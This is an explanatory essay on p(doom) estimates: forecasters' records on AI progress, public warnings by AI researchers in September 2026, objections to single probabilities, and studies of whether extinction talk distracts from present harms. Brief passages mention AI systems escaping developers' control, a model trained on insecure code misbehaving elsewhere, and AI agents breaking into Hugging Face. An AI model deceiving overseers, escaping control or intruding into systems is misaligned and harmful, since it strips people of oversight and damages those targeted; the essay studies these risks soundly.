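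Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss would mean little on its own. It matters more because so many other forecasts missed in the same direction. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. This supports the calibration objection, since the forecasters' skill did not fully carry over even to questions about next year's AI.

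Some low forecasts reflected the prize rules more than the mathematics. In the expert panel's question, a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute agreed, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that this is why Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030. Mayland's 2% may prove a good forecast even though AI solved a problem in 2026. Forecasters who gave 5% for 2026 were presumably judging whether AI would find a solution, because the waiting period would have ruled out an official decision that year.

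### Are accurate forecasters more worried?

If the people who forecast near-term events best also tended to have a high p(doom), or a low one, their record would be some reason to trust their view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such pattern among participants in the 2022 tournament. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Only a few of those questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about it.

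The participants who best guessed one another's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of both AI risk and human extinction from any cause by 2100. For extinction, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports estimates of 0.4% from the best fifth of superforecasters and 7% from the worst fifth. Among experts, the estimates were 1.1% and 32%. The best guessers may have understood their opponents' arguments better, or their own views may have been closer to the average.

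Forecasters made the opposite mistake in a 2025 biology trial, expecting too much of AI. Beginners tried to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with language models would succeed, but only 5.2% did, a slightly lower share than in the group without them.

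The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median probability of 0.18% for a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This points towards lower risk, but estimates within both groups varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 9 raised it and 30 did not change it.

A group with high estimates of AI risk did well at forecasting AI progress in 2025. About three-quarters of the 421 survey participants gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast for the year's FrontierMath score was 40%, compared with an actual score of 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on a test of machine-learning research,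 too low on cybersecurity and somewhat too high on a well-known programming test. But they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

Epoch AI compared participants by when they expected such machines to arrive, and found no significant difference in accuracy between those who said 2030 or earlier and those who said later. It did not compare them by how dangerous they thought the machines would be. The participants' success can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' failures of 2022, because the participants were forecasting only a year ahead and many of them had seen more recent models.

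### Speed and danger

Forecasters' record on AI progress bears mainly on P(R), the chance that self-improvement arrives. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey that asked how likely it was that AI's effective computing power, which includes gains from better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Such groups have often underestimated AI, which is a reason to raise those figures, but not a conclusive one. As Epoch AI warns, high scores on tidy test problems don't establish that AI can run a research project.

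A higher P(R) would raise p(doom) considerably for someone like Ruth, who put doom at 30% if self-improvement occurs, but hardly at all for a sceptic who put it at 0.5%. The mathematical results of 2026 may justify a higher P(R) for both, but don't help decide between 30% and 0.5% for P(D|R).

In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive. Someone who still trusts them on how dangerous AI is, but no longer on how fast it will advance, should move from 0.225% towards 1%. The experts gave 6% under the same assumption, but scores in mathematics or programming give no reason to prefer their figure to the superforecasters' 1%.

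## What does the number do in a debate, and what could be asked instead?

Nobody can yet show that a particular figure for P(D|R) is right, but people state such figures in public and others act on them. In September 2026 a warning that contained no probability spread around the world. A colleague added one, and within a day the figure was in the headlines.

### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected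 a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He dated the possible catastrophe to the end of the decade but gave no probability.

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps on posts collected by Zeteo. He gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

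Most of the researchers who followed gave no figure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that no viable scientific plan existed for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, supported Coxon at the time without giving a number. On 23 October, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

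CBS News and many other outlets put Hubinger's percentage in their headlines, and some changed or dropped the date attached to it. Axios wrote that the warnings were impossible to check, but that dismissing people who had seen unreleased models seemed reckless. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

The story first spread because of Coxon's post, not the percentage. The post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's reply had fewer, 40.2 million when Zeteo collected it, but that was more than the 24.1 million for the post in Coxon's thread that he was answering. His job probably helped the reply spread as much as his number did, since readers had just learned that the head of alignment science at Anthropic agreed with someone who had resigned in protest.

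Earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 made a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public was more willing to listen in 2026 because it had turned against data centres that spring. He also mentions the *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence about the risk.

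### What people use the figure for

A p(doom) can open a conversation with someone who has never heard the arguments. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends mentioning that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning founder of the field, puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%. The listener will probably ask why, and the two people can then talk about the reasons and forget the number. (The post uses Hinton's independent impression. His usual 10% to 20% would be a less dramatic way to begin.)

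People also use the figure to decide whom to ignore. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complains that people with a low p(doom) often dismiss anyone with a high one, and vice versa. This can widen the gap between groups even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five colleagues have estimates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%, which average 35%. If the two most worried leave to form their own group, they average 70% and the other three average about 12%.

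A third use of the number is to show sincerity. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A person gives up nothing by stating a percentage, so it is poor evidence against that suspicion. Coxon's departure was better evidence, because he left two months before he would have received his equity in Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, wrote that he would destroy his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but a promise is weaker evidence than leaving. Giving up equity doesn't show that the fear is justified, since the person may be mistaken.

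Finally, people cite figures to draw on experts' authority. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly quote estimates from nine researchers as evidence of alarm in the field. They say in a footnote that the numbers may be nowhere near reality and that readers should take them as reports of an emergency.

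Quoting someone's estimate is risky when they haven't explained it. Hubinger did not say how AI would kill everyone, as GDN Online noted, so readers supplied their own explanations. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport decided that Hubinger was probably talking about one narrow kind of system: agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision. Newport wanted companies to stop developing those agents, but Hubinger was worried about self-improving AI, not present models. Newport doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, so the two men disagree about the central question, but they couldn't have discovered this from the figure "more than 10%".

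### Yudkowsky's objections

Some people assume that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented p(doom), but he wishes they would stop using it. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he says he spent two decades telling people not to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, they began to trade p(doom)s. He has five objections:

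1. An estimate should depend on what people do. The chance of doom if governments ban superintelligence is a different quantity from the chance if they don't.
2. People who give the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
3. The intuitions behind the number are rough log-odds, and a person who forces them into a definite figure may damage their own thinking.
4. Most people have never had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful answer.
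5. Socially, the number works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". That puts pressure on people when they should be thinking about the factual questions, with a total only at the very end.

Two people, Vera and Sam, might both say 60%. Vera thinks a treaty would make no difference. Sam puts doom at 10% with a treaty and 70% without one, and thinks there is a one in six chance of a treaty, so his overall figure is ⅙ × 10% + ⅚ × 70% = 60%. Sam therefore has a strong reason to campaign for the treaty that Vera lacks, but comparing their p(doom)s wouldn't reveal this.

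The objection about log-odds relies on the base-10 logarithm of the odds of doom, which is 0 at even odds, 1 at 10 to 1 and 2 at 100 to 1, so each step multiplies the odds by ten. Someone whose intuition is "about even, give or take half a step" is somewhere between 24% and 76%, and "50%" makes that sound much more definite than it is. Near the extremes, percentages hide differences. Steps 2 and 3 are 99% and 99.9%, which look nearly the same, although the chance of survival is ten times higher at 99%.

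A commenter called Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had helped start the habit himself, with an essay that described humanity's log-odds of success as remote. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting to *change* the log-odds and never gave an absolute number. Orthonormal still has a point, because readers who learn that the odds are remote will want to know how remote.

His complaint about training is weaker if people may answer with a range. In 2023 an interviewer gave Jan Leike his own p(doom) as more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give the same range. An answer that broad doesn't require much practice with prediction markets. As for astrology, *In partial defence of p(doom)* grants that people defer to one another and try to guess the accepted answer, but argues that they would do so even if nobody stated a probability.

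Other commenters defended numbers more strongly. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, particularly for someone with views as firm as Yudkowsky's. Another pointed out that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. If Sam had said 60% overall but only 20% without a treaty and 10% with one, he would have known he had made a mistake. This seems a good reason to work with several numbers, which is roughly what Yudkowsky asks for in his first objection.

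### Is a single probability fatalistic?

In their footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single p(doom) "defeatist". They want a separate probability of catastrophe for each way society could respond. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If most worried people hold the second view and everybody else assumes they hold the first, their high figures could discourage efforts that would have prevented a catastrophe.

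Critics on LessWrong go further, arguing that giving odds suits spectators, while people who can affect the outcome have to decide what to do. When the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company won't either, and speed up. A low figure can also mislead people. Some people have a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and stop, but a listener who hears "2%" concludes that there is little danger and so little reason to stop.

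Defenders reply that people hold beliefs about their own actions all the time. A man reading in a library can be almost certain that he won't burst into song, even though he knows he could. In wartime, people ask whether their side will win, although the answer depends on what their side does. A school football captain playing against professionals can expect to lose and still try everything to win.

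Defenders also doubt that one person's choices affect p(doom) much. One guessed that it would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible conduct. Critics answer that, by the same reasoning, everyone would stay home on election day, and that people who think alike tend to act alike.

Both sides have a case, depending on who is using the estimate. Someone with no influence can forecast the world's response along with everything else. A president deciding whether to sign a treaty gains little from an estimate that averages over both choices.

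The critics' argument is strongest when the forecast affects what people do. Suppose two governments will each slow AI development only if they expect the other to do so. If both slow down, the chance of doom is 10%, and if neither does, it is 60%. When everyone forecasts 10%, they are expecting cooperation, so both governments slow down and the forecast is correct. A shared forecast of 60% leads both to race and is also correct, so the governments can't use accuracy to choose between the two forecasts. An observer who thinks both outcomes are equally likely will say 35%, which would not be the actual risk in either case.

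A person can have a probability for something they influence, but a single number leaves out what they most need to know, which is how their choices would change the risk. Turner seems to have seen the problem. When he gave his estimate of one in three, he said, "It depends on what we do next," and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. He would have helped his audience more by also estimating the risk with that slowdown.

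### The case for asking

Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his debate programme for their p(doom), agrees with part of the criticism. If everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, he says, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to the whole idea of such a probability, and others give a figure like 0.1%. Shapira thinks the answer may yield only about one *bit* of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, but that he can use it to infer roughly where a guest stands on much else.

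His estimate of one bit is about right. If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, the average information gained by learning whether a particular guest does is ⅓ × log₂ 3 + ⅔ × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.92 bits.

Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1%. Shapira found the debate much clearer once they had given these answers, and thinks the gap largely explains why they wanted different policies. A law that halved the risk would reduce it by 45 percentage points if it started at 90%, but by only 0.05 points if it started at 0.1%. Tegmark and Ball could therefore agree on what the law would do and what it would cost, and still vote differently. A listener who didn't know their figures might focus on the details of the law and miss the main disagreement.

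A person's view of regulation may also influence their p(doom). Someone who distrusts regulation for other reasons may be slower to accept an argument that calls for a lot of it, and so may end up with a low estimate. Comparing the two figures helps locate a disagreement, but it doesn't establish which belief came first.

Other people use the answer to decide what to talk about. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of talking to someone who builds more capable models at a leading company. If they say 80%, they don't need to be persuaded of the danger, and it is more useful to discuss what a person in their position should do. If they say less than 1%, the author assumes that they probably don't know the arguments, or are "maybe dumb in some ways", and would explain the situation to them. That assumption is unfair to some people who give low numbers. The superforecasters in the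 2022 tournament debated the subject for four months and still put the chance of extinction by 2100 well below 1%. It makes more sense to ask someone who gives a low number what they have read than to start lecturing them. According to the post, the number is also not very useful between two people who both know the basics.

Asking for a number can also bring out opinions that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Coxon wrote that senior researchers often chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet". That would be true whether the chance was one in a billion or 90%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" rules out the low end of that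 range, so it is clear that he was not describing a remote possibility.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, once declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he was not particularly confident in his answer. He added that people who routinely ask for quick guesses make the figures seem more important than they are. But in a video recorded in September 2026 for the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post.

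Nanda's two answers are consistent, though he may also have become more worried or more willing to speak. "At least 10%" is a lower limit, and a person can be confident that the risk isn't below 10% while being quite unsure whether it is 15% or 50%. A lower limit was also all he needed to argue that the risk was unacceptable. Hubinger gave one too. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI, and on that view there is little reason to work out the exact figure.

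### Questions that could replace it

**What is the smallest policy that would prevent extinction?** Yudkowsky proposes asking for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy". The answer shows how a person thinks the danger works. One commenter said that if general AI requires far larger training runs than today's, the policy would be a permanent worldwide halt that China and the United States enforce by treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million could produce it, the commenter thought perhaps no policy would be enough. A listener learns more about the commenter's view from these two sentences than from "60%". Coxon's warning was more useful for the same reason. According to The Washington Times (2026), he told reporters that recent incidents had made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to limit their pace.

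Other commenters found the question hard to interpret. They asked whose policy it meant, since the United Nations, an American regulator and the heads of twenty laboratories have very different powers. Several measures might work together even if none would be enough alone. "Prevent" is also unclear, because a policy could reduce the risk to 10%, 1% or almost nothing. One reader compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. Another thought such objections were pedantic, because a person who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. That answer is enough for a door because people have repaired many doors. With AI, two people could name the same treaty while one expected it to leave a 1% risk and the other 40%, so they would still need a number.

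**How likely is doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, with present methods?** The post about Yudkowsky's objections suggests asking this separately from the overall p(doom), to distinguish how hard the technical problem is from how well humanity will handle it. A critic replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present methods, because developers will use whatever methods exist at the time. The answer could therefore greatly exaggerate the real risk, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway. If someone gives 80% with present methods, 10% with better ones, and a one-in-four chance that the methods won't improve in time, their overall figure is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%, about a third of the 80% that a headline might quote.

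**How likely is doom under each plan?** A commenter who thinks about preventing AI takeovers works with estimates for particular situations, for example one where the leading company behaves responsibly and is three years ahead of its rivals. An invented forecaster's answers might look like this:

| What happens | Chance of this | Chance of doom if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Governments halt the largest training runs until researchers can check the results | 10% | 5% |
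| One careful company has a three-year lead and spends it on safety | 20% | 15% |
| Several companies race | 70% | 40% |

The overall p(doom) is 0.5% + 3% + 28% = 31.5%. The table also shows where effort would help. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from the race to the halt, p(doom) would fall by 3.5 points, provided the risk within each row stayed the same.

This is probably the most useful replacement for somebody choosing what to work on, and the least suitable for a short conversation. The commenter refers to "Plan A" and "Plan D" worlds, which mean nothing to someone who hasn't read the definitions. A forecaster also needs eight estimates, two for each of the four plans, depending on whether the AI secretly works against its developers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has tried both a short format and a detailed one. In 2021 he sent two carefully worded questions to about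 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and in 2023 he made a chart that covered many more of their views. According to the post about Yudkowsky's objections, the chart is too complex for anything except an occasional survey.

**What would change your mind?** One commenter wants to hear only what would change a person's estimate, not the estimate itself. This helps because people with very different estimates can still agree about a piece of evidence. Suppose researchers publish a method for checking an AI's aims, and two people both consider this ten times as likely in a world heading for safety as in one heading for doom. A pessimist at 98% has odds of doom of 49 to 1, which fall to 4.9 to 1, or about 83%. An optimist at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which fall to 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. Their estimates are still far apart, but both changed their odds by the same factor, and they can discuss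 whether ten was the right one.

However, the answers may be disappointing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even one of the best questions that sceptics and worried experts found would have narrowed their disagreement very little. People can also be wrong about how they will react, as Carlsmith was when he first estimated the risk. And some people expect no clear sign before it is too late, which is informative but ends the discussion.

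### A vague exchange, rewritten

A podcast host asks a researcher for her p(doom), and she says 20%. The host says his is 6%. She decides he doesn't understand the technology, he decides she is a pessimist by nature, and they change the subject.

The host could instead ask how likely AI is to permanently take control from people by 2045 if companies go on racing, and how likely if the United States and China agree to halt the largest training runs until outside researchers can check the results. She says 25% if they race and 5% with the agreement. To his surprise, he would give the same two figures. He then asks how likely she thinks the agreement is. She gives it a 25% chance, whereas he had assumed a 95% chance.

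- Her p(doom) is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%.
- His p(doom) is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

They agree about AI but disagree about governments, so he asks what would change her mind about the governments. She says that if both countries sign a draft with inspections by the end of 2027, she will raise her estimate of the chance of a working agreement to 75%, which will lower her p(doom) to 10%. He says that if they don't, he will lower his estimate to 50%, which will raise his p(doom) to 15%. One of them will therefore have to revise their estimates whether or not the countries sign.

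## Does trading these numbers take attention away from concrete problems?

People who call p(doom) a distraction usually make one of two complaints. Some AI safety researchers think their colleagues should discuss mechanisms and plans instead of the number. Other critics think talk of extinction draws the attention of the public and lawmakers away from fraud, bias and lost jobs. The evidence on the public is fairly reassuring, but nobody seems to have measured how researchers and legislators divide their time.

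### Up or down?

Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code can also behave badly in unrelated conversations. People on LessWrong often respond to such findings by saying that they are good or bad for alignment, and that p(doom) has gone down or up. One member has argued that these statements don't help anyone decide anything. Hearing that p(doom) has fallen a little doesn't help a policymaker write a liability law that would slow a race between companies, or help an engineer train a model whose written reasoning matches what it is really doing.

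The same critic doubts that adding reasons would help much, because gossip can carry only a few bits of information. After a finding has passed through several people, only "up" or "down" remains, and groups start to identify with one or the other. The critic would rather people passed on a detail, such as that the model trained on insecure code behaves differently from a model that a user has tricked into breaking its rules, so there may be more than one way for a model to go wrong. That is almost as short as "p(doom) is up", and it could lead to an experiment. The critic guesses that p(doom) should take up less than 5% of people's conversations.

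One reader agreed that the number gets too much attention and that changes in it are rarely interesting. But this reader would do very different work if their p(doom) were below 20%, because other problems would then be the main obstacles.

This is a good reason to know one's p(doom) roughly, but not to report every change in it. A finding that moves someone from 40% to 38% gives them no reason to change jobs. A drop from 22% to 18% might give them one, but few people know their own p(doom) that precisely. The number also doesn't identify the obstacle, because people reach the same figure for different reasons.

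The same discussion compared AI risk to games. A chess player who is losing should take more risks and complicate the position, so it helps to know who is winning. The critic, who plays go, looks at which groups of stones are weak and what the opponent is threatening, and works out the chance of winning from that. A player can use the details to choose a move and the overall estimate to decide how much risk to accept. Similarly, someone with a P(doom) of 90% might support a drastic plan that someone at 5% would consider more dangerous than AI.

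### The computer maker's forecast

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, which he calls "cognitive snack food", and others are bids for attention or reputation. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not help anyone make a better decision.

Harford takes his example from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden, who had met the strategic planners of a large mainframe manufacturer. The planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Even if their total was exactly right, they could not have learned from it that laptops and game consoles were coming. Suppose demand grew tenfold, as forecast, while mainframes' share of it fell from 90% to 5%.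 Mainframes would then supply little more than half as much computing as before.

An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a government that didn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for AI systems that escape their developers' control. But the manufacturer also needed its forecast, because planners who foresaw the laptop but had no idea of demand would not have known how many factories to build. Harford's story is a good argument against relying on the number alone, and the complaint on LessWrong is similar.

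He also thinks AI companies' predictions distract people from other dangers, including nuclear war, terrorism, financial meltdown, climate change and pandemics. He still wants serious conversations about how to prevent AI from killing everyone, as well as about regulation, jobs and misinformation, but he doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to begin them.

### The critics of September 2026

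People were already complaining about distraction before the alarm that followed Evan Hubinger's post. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already posed risks.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She suggests that people thinking about extinction may worry less about the harm AI does now, who profits from AI and who gets to regulate it. She points to the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 reports of alleged harms and near misses. In one case, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. In another, a man blackmailed a relative with sexual images of her he had made with AI.

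These cases are good evidence that AI is hurting people, but not that talk of extinction has made anyone care less about such harm. The number of reports is rising, which could mean more harm, wider use of AI or more people sending in reports. Shendruk calls the data very imprecise.

Ball (2026) adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. This fits poorly with Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, in which company leaders were only a little too optimistic about the pace of AI. The comparison doesn't test their judgement of the danger, though, and they may still have a commercial reason to exaggerate it.

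Gold objects instead that a percentage implies evidence nobody has. Epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, could study infected populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. Gold still thinks it is reasonable to warn the public about AI and explain how things could go wrong. If everyone took his advice and stopped giving percentages, extinction might get just as much attention, since Jacob Coxon's warning spread without one.

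In *The contagion of fear*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) compares the warnings to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends walked into a computer lab full of students writing term papers, announced that a virus was spreading, and told everyone to eject their floppy disks. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. Cantrill concludes that experts hold the public's trust and must be especially careful when raising an alarm (quoted in Willison, 2026). He complains that Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how they would happen, and without being an expert on either.

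Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger apparently believe what they said. His story shows how much harm a false alarm can do, but not that this alarm is false. He is right that biologists should be involved. Some already took part in the 2025 survey on human-caused epidemics, but they were considering 100,000 deaths, which is very far from extinction.

### Looking for the distraction

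*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. For each supposed effect, such as hype and investment in AI, it examines whether talk of existential risk caused the effect and whether the effect draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the hype is that ChatGPT increased interest in AI, which then led to both more investment and more fear. According to the paper, some messages could distract people, particularly abstract ones that are about future systems only and openly play down current harms.

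Near the end of 2023, someone who works in AI governance looked in five places for signs that fear of extinction, which had surged that spring, was distracting people from AI's present harms. If it was, concern about those harms should have declined over the following months.

In policy, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, a prominent campaigner against biased AI, called it comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month is a better example of existential risk crowding out present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other national and international bodies were already handling present harms.

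The researcher then estimated how Google searches for 14 topics changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. The estimate accounted for general interest in AI.

| Topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
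| Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | −0.1 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, the effect could easily be zero. It was clearly negative for copyright and AI ethics, and clearly positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. The method is rough, and it also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who is known for working on that subject.

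Critics who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. Three of them, including Arvind Narayanan, had sudden jumps in followers around the time extinction was in the news. But some of the new followers may have come for the argument about doom rather than for the critics' work on bias or privacy.

Funding for work on present harms did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so its yearly support rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the alarm.

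The researcher was not convinced by the last comparison, which was with environmentalism. People sometimes argue that nobody accuses climate activists of distracting the public from overfishing or habitat loss. The researcher replied that some conservationists do complain about this, and that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths yet often gets less attention than climate change. Rich countries mostly dealt with air pollution before they worried about the climate, so this history doesn't settle whether concern about one problem takes attention away from others.

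Together, the five comparisons make a large distraction in 2023 unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. They also cover only a few months, long before the alarm of September 2026. The researcher, who was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics, came to think the underlying disagreement was about how big the risks are. If the chance of extinction is negligible, time spent on it is wasted even if no other subject suffers.

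### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed mainly in subject.

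Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
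| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and a few could look significant by luck.

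Only one result fits the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The result did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as May's. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

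The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Months of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas a person with only an hour to spend on a campaign has to choose among them. The experiments varied the subject of the headlines but not whether participants saw a probability, so the results can't show whether p(doom) figures do more harm or good than a warning in words.

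### Hours that nobody has counted

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts these results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. For example, voters could care about fraud as much as ever while the officials who are supposed to prevent it spend their time on superintelligence.

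Suppose a legislative committee has 200 hours a year and spends 20 of them on AI, all on fraud and privacy. After a warning about extinction, it spends 50 hours on AI, 30 of them on fraud and privacy. The share of AI time spent on these present harms falls from 100% to 60%, but they get ten more hours. The 30 extra hours for AI come from other subjects, perhaps including pandemics, which is what worries Harford. If the committee instead kept to 20 hours on AI and moved eight of them to extinction, fraud and privacy would lose eight hours. A count of hearings and staff hours could show which of these has happened, but opinion surveys can't.

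Nobody appears to have tested the complaint about researchers this way either. The suggested limit of 5% of conversations is a guess, and it is unclear whether AI safety researchers now spend more or less time than that on p(doom).

Some work also helps with both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, they did immediate damage and gave people a reason to worry about losing control of stronger systems. A company that improves its monitoring of agents after such an incident is working on both problems.

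### Forecasts of smaller disasters

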